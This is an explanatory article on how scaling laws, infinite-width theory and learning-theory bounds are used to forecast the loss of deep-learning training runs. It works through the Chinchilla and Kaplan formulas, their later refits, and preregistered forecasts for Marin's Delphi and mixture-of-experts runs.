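# Predicting deep-learning outcomes from scaling laws and infinite-width theory: what these tools can and cannot forecast

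## What does it mean to predict the outcome of a training run?

Deep learning is a way of building software by training a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. People choose the network, and a computer tunes its numbers on examples until it does its job well. A training run is one round of this tuning from start to finish. Its outcome is the finished model, including how well it predicts, which tasks it can do, and how it behaves on inputs unlike the ones it learned from.

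Developers would like to forecast the outcome of a training run before they pay for it, and they can draw on three bodies of work. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of small runs and extrapolate to large ones. Infinite-width theory replaces the real network with an idealised one that has infinitely many neurons in each layer, whose behaviour mathematicians can sometimes calculate exactly. Classical learning theory, which is older than both, consists of theorems that bound how much a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data.

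### A training run, step by step

Marin, a community that develops language models in the open, released a family of models named Delphi in 2026. The largest is a convenient example because Marin published its settings in *About Delphi*. Like other language models, it takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. The model computes these probabilities through 51 layers, each of which turns one list of numbers per token into another. Each list passed between layers has 5,376 numbers, and this length is the network's width, the number of neurons in a layer. The layers use 24,963,098,112 adjustable numbers, called parameters, and researchers write N for the number of parameters.

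The parameters start at random values, so the model's first predictions are useless. Training improves them by reducing a penalty. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the penalty for that token is −log p, using the natural logarithm and measured in nats. A confident correct prediction has a penalty close to zero. A probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6 nats, the level at which *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*, a public demonstration of a smaller model in the family, colours a word bright red. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a penalty of about 11.8 nats on every token. The average penalty over many tokens is called the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information.

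Next comes gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer works out how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly; the list of all these slopes is the gradient. It then moves every parameter a little way downhill. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Delphi's largest run repeated a refined version of this step 74,883 times, each time on a fresh batch of about 8.4 million tokens, for a total of D = 628 billion tokens.

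The learning rate and the batch size are hyperparameters, settings that the builders choose before training and that gradient descent does not change. In this run the learning rate rose over the first tenth of the steps, held steady, and fell to zero over the last fifth. Marin wrote a training recipe, a set of rules that turns a compute budget into a configuration, instead of choosing such settings separately for each model. The model card of a smaller model in the same family, Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, lists the same architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule, but 33 layers, a width of 3,328 and batches 64 times smaller.

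Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Each parameter takes part in roughly six operations per training token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient, so C is about 6ND. This estimate leaves out some operations. For the largest Delphi model it gives 9.4 × 10²², close to the round figure of 10²³ on its model card.

A low loss on the training text proves little by itself, because a model could in principle memorise the text. Builders therefore also measure the loss on text kept out of training. Most forecasts predict this loss, called the held-out or test loss.

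The only sure way to find out what a training run will produce is still to carry it out. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) divide a deep-learning system into its architecture, data, task and learning rule. They point out that all four are explicit and that anyone with access can record every parameter and gradient during training. They attribute the difficulty of prediction to complexity, because the four ingredients interact nonlinearly across billions of parameters and real data are hard to describe simply.

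### Which outcome?

"How will it turn out?" can mean several things, and a good answer to one is often a poor answer to another.

The simplest quantity to predict is the loss on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Another is the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on held-out data and its error on the training data. The gap can be wide when a large network trains for many passes over a small set of labelled images, and it is usually small when a language model trains on most of its text only once. Much of classical theory concerns only the gap. A model with a small gap can still be poor, because a network that has learned nothing does equally badly on both sets.

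Users care more about scores on downstream tasks, which are tests given to a model after pretraining (its long first phase of training on general text). For Delphi, Marin forecast scores on three: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school arithmetic in words). Such scores can stay flat while a model improves. Suppose the probability a model gives to the right answer on a four-way question rises from 0.05 to 0.25, while a wrong answer stays at 0.4. The model still picks the wrong answer, so its score doesn't change. Marin reports this pattern in its own suite, where accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ operations even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

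Marin trained Delphi on an English-heavy mixture of web text, code and mathematics, so a loss measured on that mixture is a poor guide to how well the model handles Finnish. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a mismatch between the training data and the data a model meets in use. Performance on the new data needs its own forecast because extra compute does not help all data equally. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs (2025)* compares models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and finds that gains differ, for example, across fields of knowledge. Average performance can therefore improve as predicted while some users fall further behind.

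Finally, adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered to cause mistakes. The attacker picks the worst input available within some limit, such as a maximum change to each pixel of an image. This limit is part of the threat model, the description of what the attacker may do, and a robustness figure is meaningless without a threat model. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that natural distribution shift does not supply one. Good accuracy on unfamiliar photographs is therefore no evidence of good accuracy on photographs altered by an attacker.

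### What rides on the answer

One reason to predict the outcome of a training run is the money at stake. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars by dividing the operation count by a chip's useful speed and multiplying by its hourly rent. With their assumptions about chips, efficiency and prices, a run of 10²³ operations costs between $120,000 and $560,000. Epoch AI, a research group, projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing on trend. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

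Forecasting also costs money. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which Denain and Wu attribute only about $500 million to the final training runs of released models. The rest included spending on smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data, and basic research. A method that needs fewer or smaller trial runs would save money even if its forecasts were no more accurate.

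Prediction matters even more for safety decisions, since developers make some of them before there is a model to test. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that in November 2026 the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He proposed limits, based on loss and other measurements, that companies would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better.

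A limit of that kind depends on a developer being able to predict roughly what loss a run will reach and having some idea of what a model can do at that loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 reached a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation set and GPT-4 about 0.91, but it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at those levels. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

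Comparing losses between companies is also difficult because they split text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If two models each have a total loss of 30 nats on a sentence, they predict it equally well. But a model that splits the sentence into 12 tokens has a loss of 2.5 nats per token, while one that splits it into 15 has a loss of 2.0. Losses are comparable only on the same text with the same tokens, or after conversion to a common unit such as bits per byte.

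### Extrapolation, calculation and proof

The three bodies of work differ in what a forecaster must know at the outset, and they go wrong in different ways.

To extrapolate, researchers train a series of small models under one recipe, fit a curve to the results (usually a power law plus a constant) and read off its value at the larger size. Some of the error comes from noise, because two runs that differ only in their random starting values end at slightly different losses. More small runs reduce that error, but the forecast can still fail if the trend bends beyond the last point or the builders change the recipe as they scale up. Zhao notes in a monograph that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without giving a full causal mechanism, in which case the fitted curve doesn't show where it will stop holding.

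In principle, a forecaster can calculate an outcome from a simplified limit without any finished runs. The inputs are the architecture, the distribution of the starting parameters, the learning rule and some statistics of the data. Simon and colleagues compare the approach to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but which still describes gas in a real container. An infinitely wide network is simpler than a finite one because the forecaster can follow the population of neurons as a whole instead of tracking each one. Errors come from differences between the idealised network and the actual one, and they can be systematic. In the best-known limit, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel, governs all of training, and the network's internal features barely change. Real networks do change their features, so the calculation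 often overstates how many examples they need, as Simon and colleagues note.

A worst-case bound is a theorem that limits how large the test error can be. The classical kind, uniform convergence, covers every function that the network could represent. It assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and it derives the limit from the number of training examples and a measure of how rich that collection of functions is. For instance, it might establish that with 95% probability the test error is no more than a certain number of points above the training error. As long as the assumptions hold, that limit fails at most 5% of the time. However, these bounds are loose. If a classifier errs on 5% of new images and the theorem caps the figure at 100%, the bound is correct but useless, and is called vacuous.

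Simon and colleagues want theory to favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That seems right for a developer deciding how to spend a budget, because an estimate that is usually close is more useful than a bound that always holds. The preference is less clearly right for someone who has to rule out a disaster, because an average-case prediction guarantees nothing about the worst case. A bound would provide that guarantee if it were tight and its assumptions matched the conditions in which people use the model.

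### When a forecast deserves credit

A prediction is more convincing when it is recorded before the result is known. Marin registered its forecast for the largest Delphi run in advance, using smaller models and 300 times less compute than the run itself. The final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. A good fit is much easier to get afterward. A researcher with twenty finished runs can try several formulas, drop a data point that doesn't fit, or start the curve a little later. Each choice may look reasonable, but together they can make the curve match the data. Hiding the largest runs and predicting them from the rest is a fairer test, but it is still weaker than a forecast recorded beforehand, because the researcher may know the hidden results and can keep adjusting the fit until it matches them.

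Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, took similar precautions when they tested how well language models and statistical curve fitters predict training runs. They collected 682 real runs, showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run, and scored its predictions at eight later points. They fixed their three main test sets, of 150 runs each, before evaluating any model, so nobody could choose runs that favored a particular method. Because the runs had already finished, this was a careful back-test, which is not quite as strong a test as Marin's forecast.

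A forecast should also come with a range. Zhao and colleagues asked for a middle estimate at every point, along with a value that the outcome should fall below one time in ten and a value that it should exceed one time in ten. Anyone can then check over many runs how often the outcome fell outside the range. A single forecast, however accurate, cannot show whether a forecaster's ranges are reliable. It matters just as much that the forecaster state the sizes, data and recipes for which they expect the method to hold.

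Last, the error needs something to stand beside it. Weather forecasters measure skill against a naive rule such as "tomorrow will be like today", and Zhao and colleagues do the same with the rule that the curve stays at its last observed value:

skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast) / (average error of the naive rule)

A perfect forecast scores 1, the naive rule scores 0, and a forecast worse than the naive rule scores below 0. Scores over many runs use the geometric mean of the error ratios. On smooth loss curves, the best curve fitter scored 0.62 and the best language model 0.66. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from ratings of its attempts, the best curve fitter scored 0.13 and the best language model 0.43. No method reliably flagged failing runs in advance.

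For loss, "no change" is a weak baseline, since everybody knows that loss will keep falling. A plain fitted curve is a stronger one, and a new method should beat it. But even the weak baseline helps in interpreting an error like 0.2%. Suppose the best small model had a loss of 2.40 nats and the large one ended at 2.20. A forecast of no change would miss by 0.20, while a 0.2% error is a miss of about 0.0044, so the skill is 0.98. If the small model had already reached 2.21, the same 0.2% error would give a skill of only 0.56. Marin's model cards report the error without a range or a naive forecast for comparison, so the error alone doesn't show how hard the prediction was.

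The same test applies to theory. A calculation from an infinite-width limit deserves credit if the theorist did not tune it to the network in question and it is more accurate than a simple fit to a few small runs. To be useful, an upper bound on a classifier's error must be below the error rate of random guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

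## How does a scaling law turn small training runs into a forecast?

To extrapolate from small training runs to a large one, researchers first need a formula to fit. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the most popular one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before, and the other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because a sentence can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms shrink as N and D grow, and α and β determine how fast.

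### The ladder of small runs

All the runs must follow one training recipe, but their settings can differ. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the length of the learning-rate schedule to the number of tokens in each run, because a schedule more than 25% too long clearly raised the final loss.

The next step is to train a ladder, a series of models of increasing size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A good ladder varies the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, separately. If every model were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, N and D would always rise together, and it would be hard to separate the effect of too few parameters from the effect of too little data.

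The researchers then record the final loss of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues used a smoothed training loss, which is a fair substitute for held-out loss here because no run went through its data more than once. The researchers estimate the five constants from the values of N, D and the loss across all the runs.

### Why the constant has to come off first

Suppose D is so large that the data term vanishes. Subtracting E and taking logarithms gives

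log(L − E) = log A − α log N

This is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) stresses that the line describes the excess loss, L − E, not the loss itself.

A forecast that ignores the loss floor E can be too low. Suppose E is 1.8 nats and the excess loss above it halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. Four models, each ten times larger than the last, could then have losses of 2.6, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.9. Their excesses are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which form a straight line on logarithmic axes. A forecaster who ignored E and drew a line through the first two losses on the same axes would predict 1.86 for the third model and 1.58 for the fourth, which is below the floor.

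Zhao and Ren derive that halving the excess takes 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource, where α is the exponent. With α = 0.35, that is about seven times as many parameters.

Nobody can measure E directly, so it has to be estimated in the fit along with the exponents. The errors in these estimates are linked because a higher estimate of E leaves less excess loss, which must then fall more steeply to match the same runs.

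### Finding the five constants

A computer searches for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. For each run it takes z, the difference between the logarithm of the formula's loss and the logarithm of the measured loss. A z of 0.01 is a miss of about 1%. It then converts each z into a penalty called the Huber loss:

½z² if |z| ≤ δ, otherwise δ(|z| − ½δ)

The best constants give the lowest total penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, so the penalty grows linearly once the error exceeds about 0.1%. A run with a 10% error counts roughly ten times as much as one with a 1% error. With squared errors it would count a hundred times as much, and a single failed run could shift the whole curve. Larger values of δ made the fit follow the smallest runs too closely and predict larger, held-out runs poorly.

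The search starts from a guess and reduces the fitting error step by step, so it can stop at constants that are not the best ones. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore ran it from 4,500 starting points, a grid of five values each for α, β and log E and six each for log A and log B, and kept the best result. Even then, very different constants can fit the same runs almost equally well, as *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows.

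The original fit went wrong at this step. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. They excluded five outliers, refitted the formula and got different constants. One of the original authors confirmed the cause: the program had averaged the penalties instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the search stopped early. The published range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 runs.

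### Dividing a compute budget

The formula also answers a question that developers face before every large run: should a fixed amount of compute go into a bigger model or into more data? Since C is about 6ND, choosing N fixes D at C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves only N to choose:

L(N) = E + A N^(−α) + B (6N/C)^β

At the lowest point of this curve the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

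αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, a 1% increase in parameters lowers the first term by exactly as much as the matching cut in data raises the second. Solving for N and D gives

N = G (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α+β), b = α/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The best number of tokens per parameter, D/N, is therefore proportional to C raised to the power (α−β)/(α+β). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the fitted α and β are nearly equal, so this power is close to zero and the ratio hardly changes with compute. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this nearly constant ratio.

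The rule minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model on many more tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

### A worked forecast

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Their paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The parameter term is 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163. Adding E gives a forecast loss of 1.94 nats per token.

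Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise versions of these constants in the paper's source files, including β = 0.2849. Their own estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The three sets give the following forecasts for Chinchilla:

| Constants | E | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
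| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 3%, but the terms differ much more. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by 15%, because the formula raises a number in the trillions to that power. The refitted constants halve the data term and move most of the difference into E.

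These differences change the estimate of how best to split compute between parameters and data. At the best split, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With the unrounded original constants, the two sides are 0.029 and 0.041 for Chinchilla, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. The optimum for the same compute would be 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. With the refitted constants, both sides are 0.028, and the optimum is 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to Chinchilla's actual values.

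The faulty fit may also have misled later work. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the compute used to train Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, the original formula gives an optimum of 40 billion parameters. On another dataset, C4, a different method gives 73 billion. The refitted constants give about 72 billion for the original dataset, so most of the gap probably came from the fitting error rather than from the change of dataset.

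Even a sound fit leaves a wide range of forecasts far beyond the small runs it was fitted to. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues find that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their estimates. A new training recipe also needs its own fit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same procedure to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. The exponents are similar, but the best split of compute between model size and data uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as under Chinchilla's rule.

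### From learning curves to Chinchilla

The method is older than today's large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu trained models on 0.1% of a dataset, then 0.2%, then 0.4% and so on. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time. In all four areas, error fell as a power of the amount of data.

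Existing theory mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but measured exponents were between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures reduced the error but did not make it fall faster as data increased. Hestness and colleagues also described where the power law stops holding. With very little data, a model performs about as well as guessing, and with a great deal, its error approaches a floor.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the approach to model size and compute. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. Their formula has no E:

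L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

N_c and D_c are fitted constants, and the exponents α_N and α_D are 0.076 and 0.095. With plenty of data, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The team knew the trend had to flatten eventually, because text is never fully predictable. They calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

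The two formulas also differ in how N and D interact. In Hoffmann and colleagues' sum, ten times more data lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a small model as for a large one. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the gain depends on the model's size. Some later papers restore this dependence by keeping E but raising the sum of the other two terms to a further power. *Skaling* (2026), which combines ideas from both formulas, reports smaller errors than the plain sum in most of its extrapolation tests. The plain sum can fit a set of runs well but do worse on larger ones, as *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found with the original Chinchilla data.

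### Why two teams split the same budget differently

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. By these exponents, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice the data. OpenAI later trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents close to 0.5 for both, so model size and data should grow in roughly equal proportion.

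A direct test supported the newer estimate of the best model size for a given amount of compute. At 10²¹ training operations, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, near the newer estimate, reached a lower loss than a 4.7-billion-parameter model, near the earlier one. Chinchilla then beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

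The gap between the two rules widens with scale. Applied literally to Chinchilla's compute budget, the earlier rule would give a model of about 820 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.04 nats for that model, which a run that divided its compute well between parameters and tokens could reach with less than a sixth of the budget.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. This is plausible, but two papers from 2024 found that the schedule accounts for little of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run and measured the loss partway through, before the learning rate had come down. Those losses were too high, which made short runs look worse than they were.

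Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked at how the teams counted parameters. A language model has a table, the embedding, that turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their count because their curves were cleaner without it. The embedding holds a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can hold most of a small model's. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million parameters outside the embedding has 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion outside it has 1.05 billion in total. A 1,000-fold increase in Kaplan's count is therefore only about a 180-fold increase in total parameters.

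For the smallest models, the total parameter count grows roughly as the cube root of the count without embeddings, so the parameter term falls with an exponent of α/3 instead of α. Replacing α with α/3 in β/(α+β), with the refitted constants, raises the result from 0.51 to 0.76. Pearce and Song also used Chinchilla's formula to simulate the earlier study, with the same range of model sizes and without counting embeddings. They got 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

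The missing E also explains much of the disagreement over how fast loss falls with compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as C^(−0.057), while in Chinchilla's formula the loss above E falls as C^(−0.155), or as C^(−0.178) with the refitted constants. Pearce and Song fitted a power law without the constant E to their simulated small runs and got exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, close to Kaplan's 0.057.

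In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the earlier result with real training runs on two datasets, then corrected one suspected fault at a time. The table gives the exponent a, where the best model size grows as C^a. Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate.

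| Set-up | RefinedWeb data | OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the model's final list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for the larger models in the study and by about 90% for the smallest.

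The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. This warm-up could be longer than a small model's entire ideal run, so the model needed extra data just to finish it. This made small models seem to need more data than they did, so the best amount of data seemed to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

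Tuning mattered for a similar reason. With batches of about half a million tokens, the smallest runs had only a few hundred steps to learn. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this problem and corrected for batch size by calculation, which lowered the exponent from 0.88 in their raw runs to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned their models but restored the old counting and the old warm-up, they got 0.72. They therefore attribute the published figure to counting and warm-up together. Pearce and Song come close to it with counting alone, so how much the warm-up contributed is still uncertain.

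Learning-rate decay barely changed the best split between model size and data in either study, but Porian and colleagues found that it lowered the loss substantially, especially at larger scales. Small runs without decay can therefore predict the best model size well but the loss of a final run with decay poorly.

The faults in counting, warm-up and tuning all affect the smallest models most and fade as models grow. They therefore change the slope of the line on logarithmic axes, whereas an error of the same proportion at every size would only shift it. The wrong slope then affects every forecast beyond the range of the small runs.

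## How accurate are forecasts of training loss?

In the best published tests, forecasts were within 1% of the measured loss for runs outside the fit that used up to about 300 times the compute of the largest run in it. Forecasts of the compute needed to reach a particular loss are far less reliable, and both kinds of forecast hold only for a particular training recipe.

### Forecasts tested on larger runs

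OpenAI made the practice famous in 2023 by reporting that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance, including its final loss, from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

The Delphi forecast is easier to check because the recipe, the models and the data behind the charts are public. Marin trained small models at a series of fixed compute budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and used them to forecast the loss of a run of 10²³ operations to within 0.2%. Its recipe lowered the learning rate as the number of training tokens grew. Marin also repeated some of the larger runs from different random starting values, so anyone can measure how much the final loss varies by chance.

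Marin then made a forecast for a different architecture, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many sub-networks in a layer. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active for any given token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives the registered forecast as 2.252, and a summary published with his post reports that the final loss came in below it. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the result within 1% of the forecast, which implies a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25. A second mixture-of-experts model, Snowball, also finished within 1% of its target, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

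The forecast for Marin's largest run is harder to score. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team predicted the result from runs 300 times smaller and treated the prediction as a lower bound on performance, because it planned to keep improving the model during training. By the time the run ended on 5 November 2026, the team had changed the data mixture and twice increased the length of text the model reads at once. If the final loss is lower than the forecast, it will be difficult to separate the effect of those changes from forecasting error.

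The method also works outside language. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify jets. Jets are sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. They fitted Chinchilla's formula to 136 small runs, each using at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, and then trained five larger models.

| Parameters | Compute | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
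|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The average error is 0.26%, and the last model used 113 times more compute than any run in the fit. But the losses in the table are all close together, so guessing that the largest of the five models would have the same loss as the smallest would have given an error of only 3.6%. The formula's error of 0.22% is still much smaller, so the forecast was informative. It predicted a fall of 0.024 across the five models, and the measured fall was 0.028.

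Despite this accuracy, the loss floor, E, remained almost unknown. Uslu and colleagues could set it anywhere from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no effect on the fit, even though a floor of zero is impossible here because some jets are ambiguous. The forecasts were accurate because the models' losses were still far above any plausible floor. The floor's exact value would matter more for models closer to it.

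### From an error in loss to an error in compute

An accurate forecast of loss can still lead a developer to misjudge how much compute it will take to reach a certain loss, or how much compute a better recipe would save.

Suppose the excess loss, L − E, falls as C^(−γ) when the developer splits compute well between parameters and data. To lower the loss by a further amount ΔL, the developer must multiply the compute by

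[(L − E) / (L − E − ΔL)]^(1/γ)

With the refitted Chinchilla constants, γ is 0.178 and the exponent 1/γ is about 5.6, so a small change in the bracket produces a large change in compute. The bracket also depends only on the excess loss, which is a small part of a good model's total loss. The table applies the formula to Chinchilla and to a hypothetical run with 300 times as much compute.

| Run | Loss | Excess above E | Extra compute to lower loss by 0.2% | Extra compute to lower loss by 1% |
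|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.97 | 0.156 | 1.15 times | 2.1 times |
| 300 times Chinchilla's compute | 1.87 | 0.056 | 1.5 times | 9.6 times |

For the larger run, a loss forecast 1% too low would make the developer underestimate the compute needed by a factor of almost ten.

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured how much forecasts from equally good fits can differ. They took four published ladders, including Delphi's and the runs recovered from the Chinchilla chart, and fitted the usual five constants to each by the standard method. Then they searched for other sets of constants that fit the same runs at least as well, and compared the highest and lowest resulting curves at 300 times the ladder's largest compute. Depending on the ladder, the two curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The true ranges could be wider, because the search may have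 missed more extreme fits.

Some of this disagreement comes from searches that stop before they find the best constants. Across the four ladders, the standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. A better search would help but would not always be enough. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute.

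One proposed method finds the whole family of good fits instead of a single one. It divides the possible values of the formula's constants into boxes and calculates a lower bound on the fitting error within each box. If that bound is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box into smaller ones and repeats. The remaining boxes contain every near-best fit, so they can be used to calculate the highest and lowest forecasts for a larger run. The method doesn't show which forecasts within that range are more likely, and it assumes that the formula is right.

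These findings are compatible with Delphi's success, because Marin forecast the loss at a known amount of compute. On the curve in the table, using 14 times more compute than the larger run would lower the loss by only 1.1%, and using 146 times more would lower it by 1.8%. Two fits can therefore differ a hundredfold in compute and still be within 2% of each other in loss. The forecast's error of 0.2% is smaller than this would guarantee, so either Marin's ladder and fit were unusually good or Marin was somewhat lucky. Marin reports only "within 1%" for the mixture-of-experts results, which suggests that forecasts won't reliably be accurate to 0.2%.

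### Badly tuned small models

The formula assumes that every model in the ladder reaches close to the lowest loss possible for its size and data. A poor learning rate raises a small model's loss, and the formula cannot separate that increase from the effect of the model's size.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much hyperparameter tuning small models need before scaling laws fitted to them can predict larger models. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and extrapolated them to models with up to 268 million. When they kept the best of 4 hyperparameter combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 16 combinations, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

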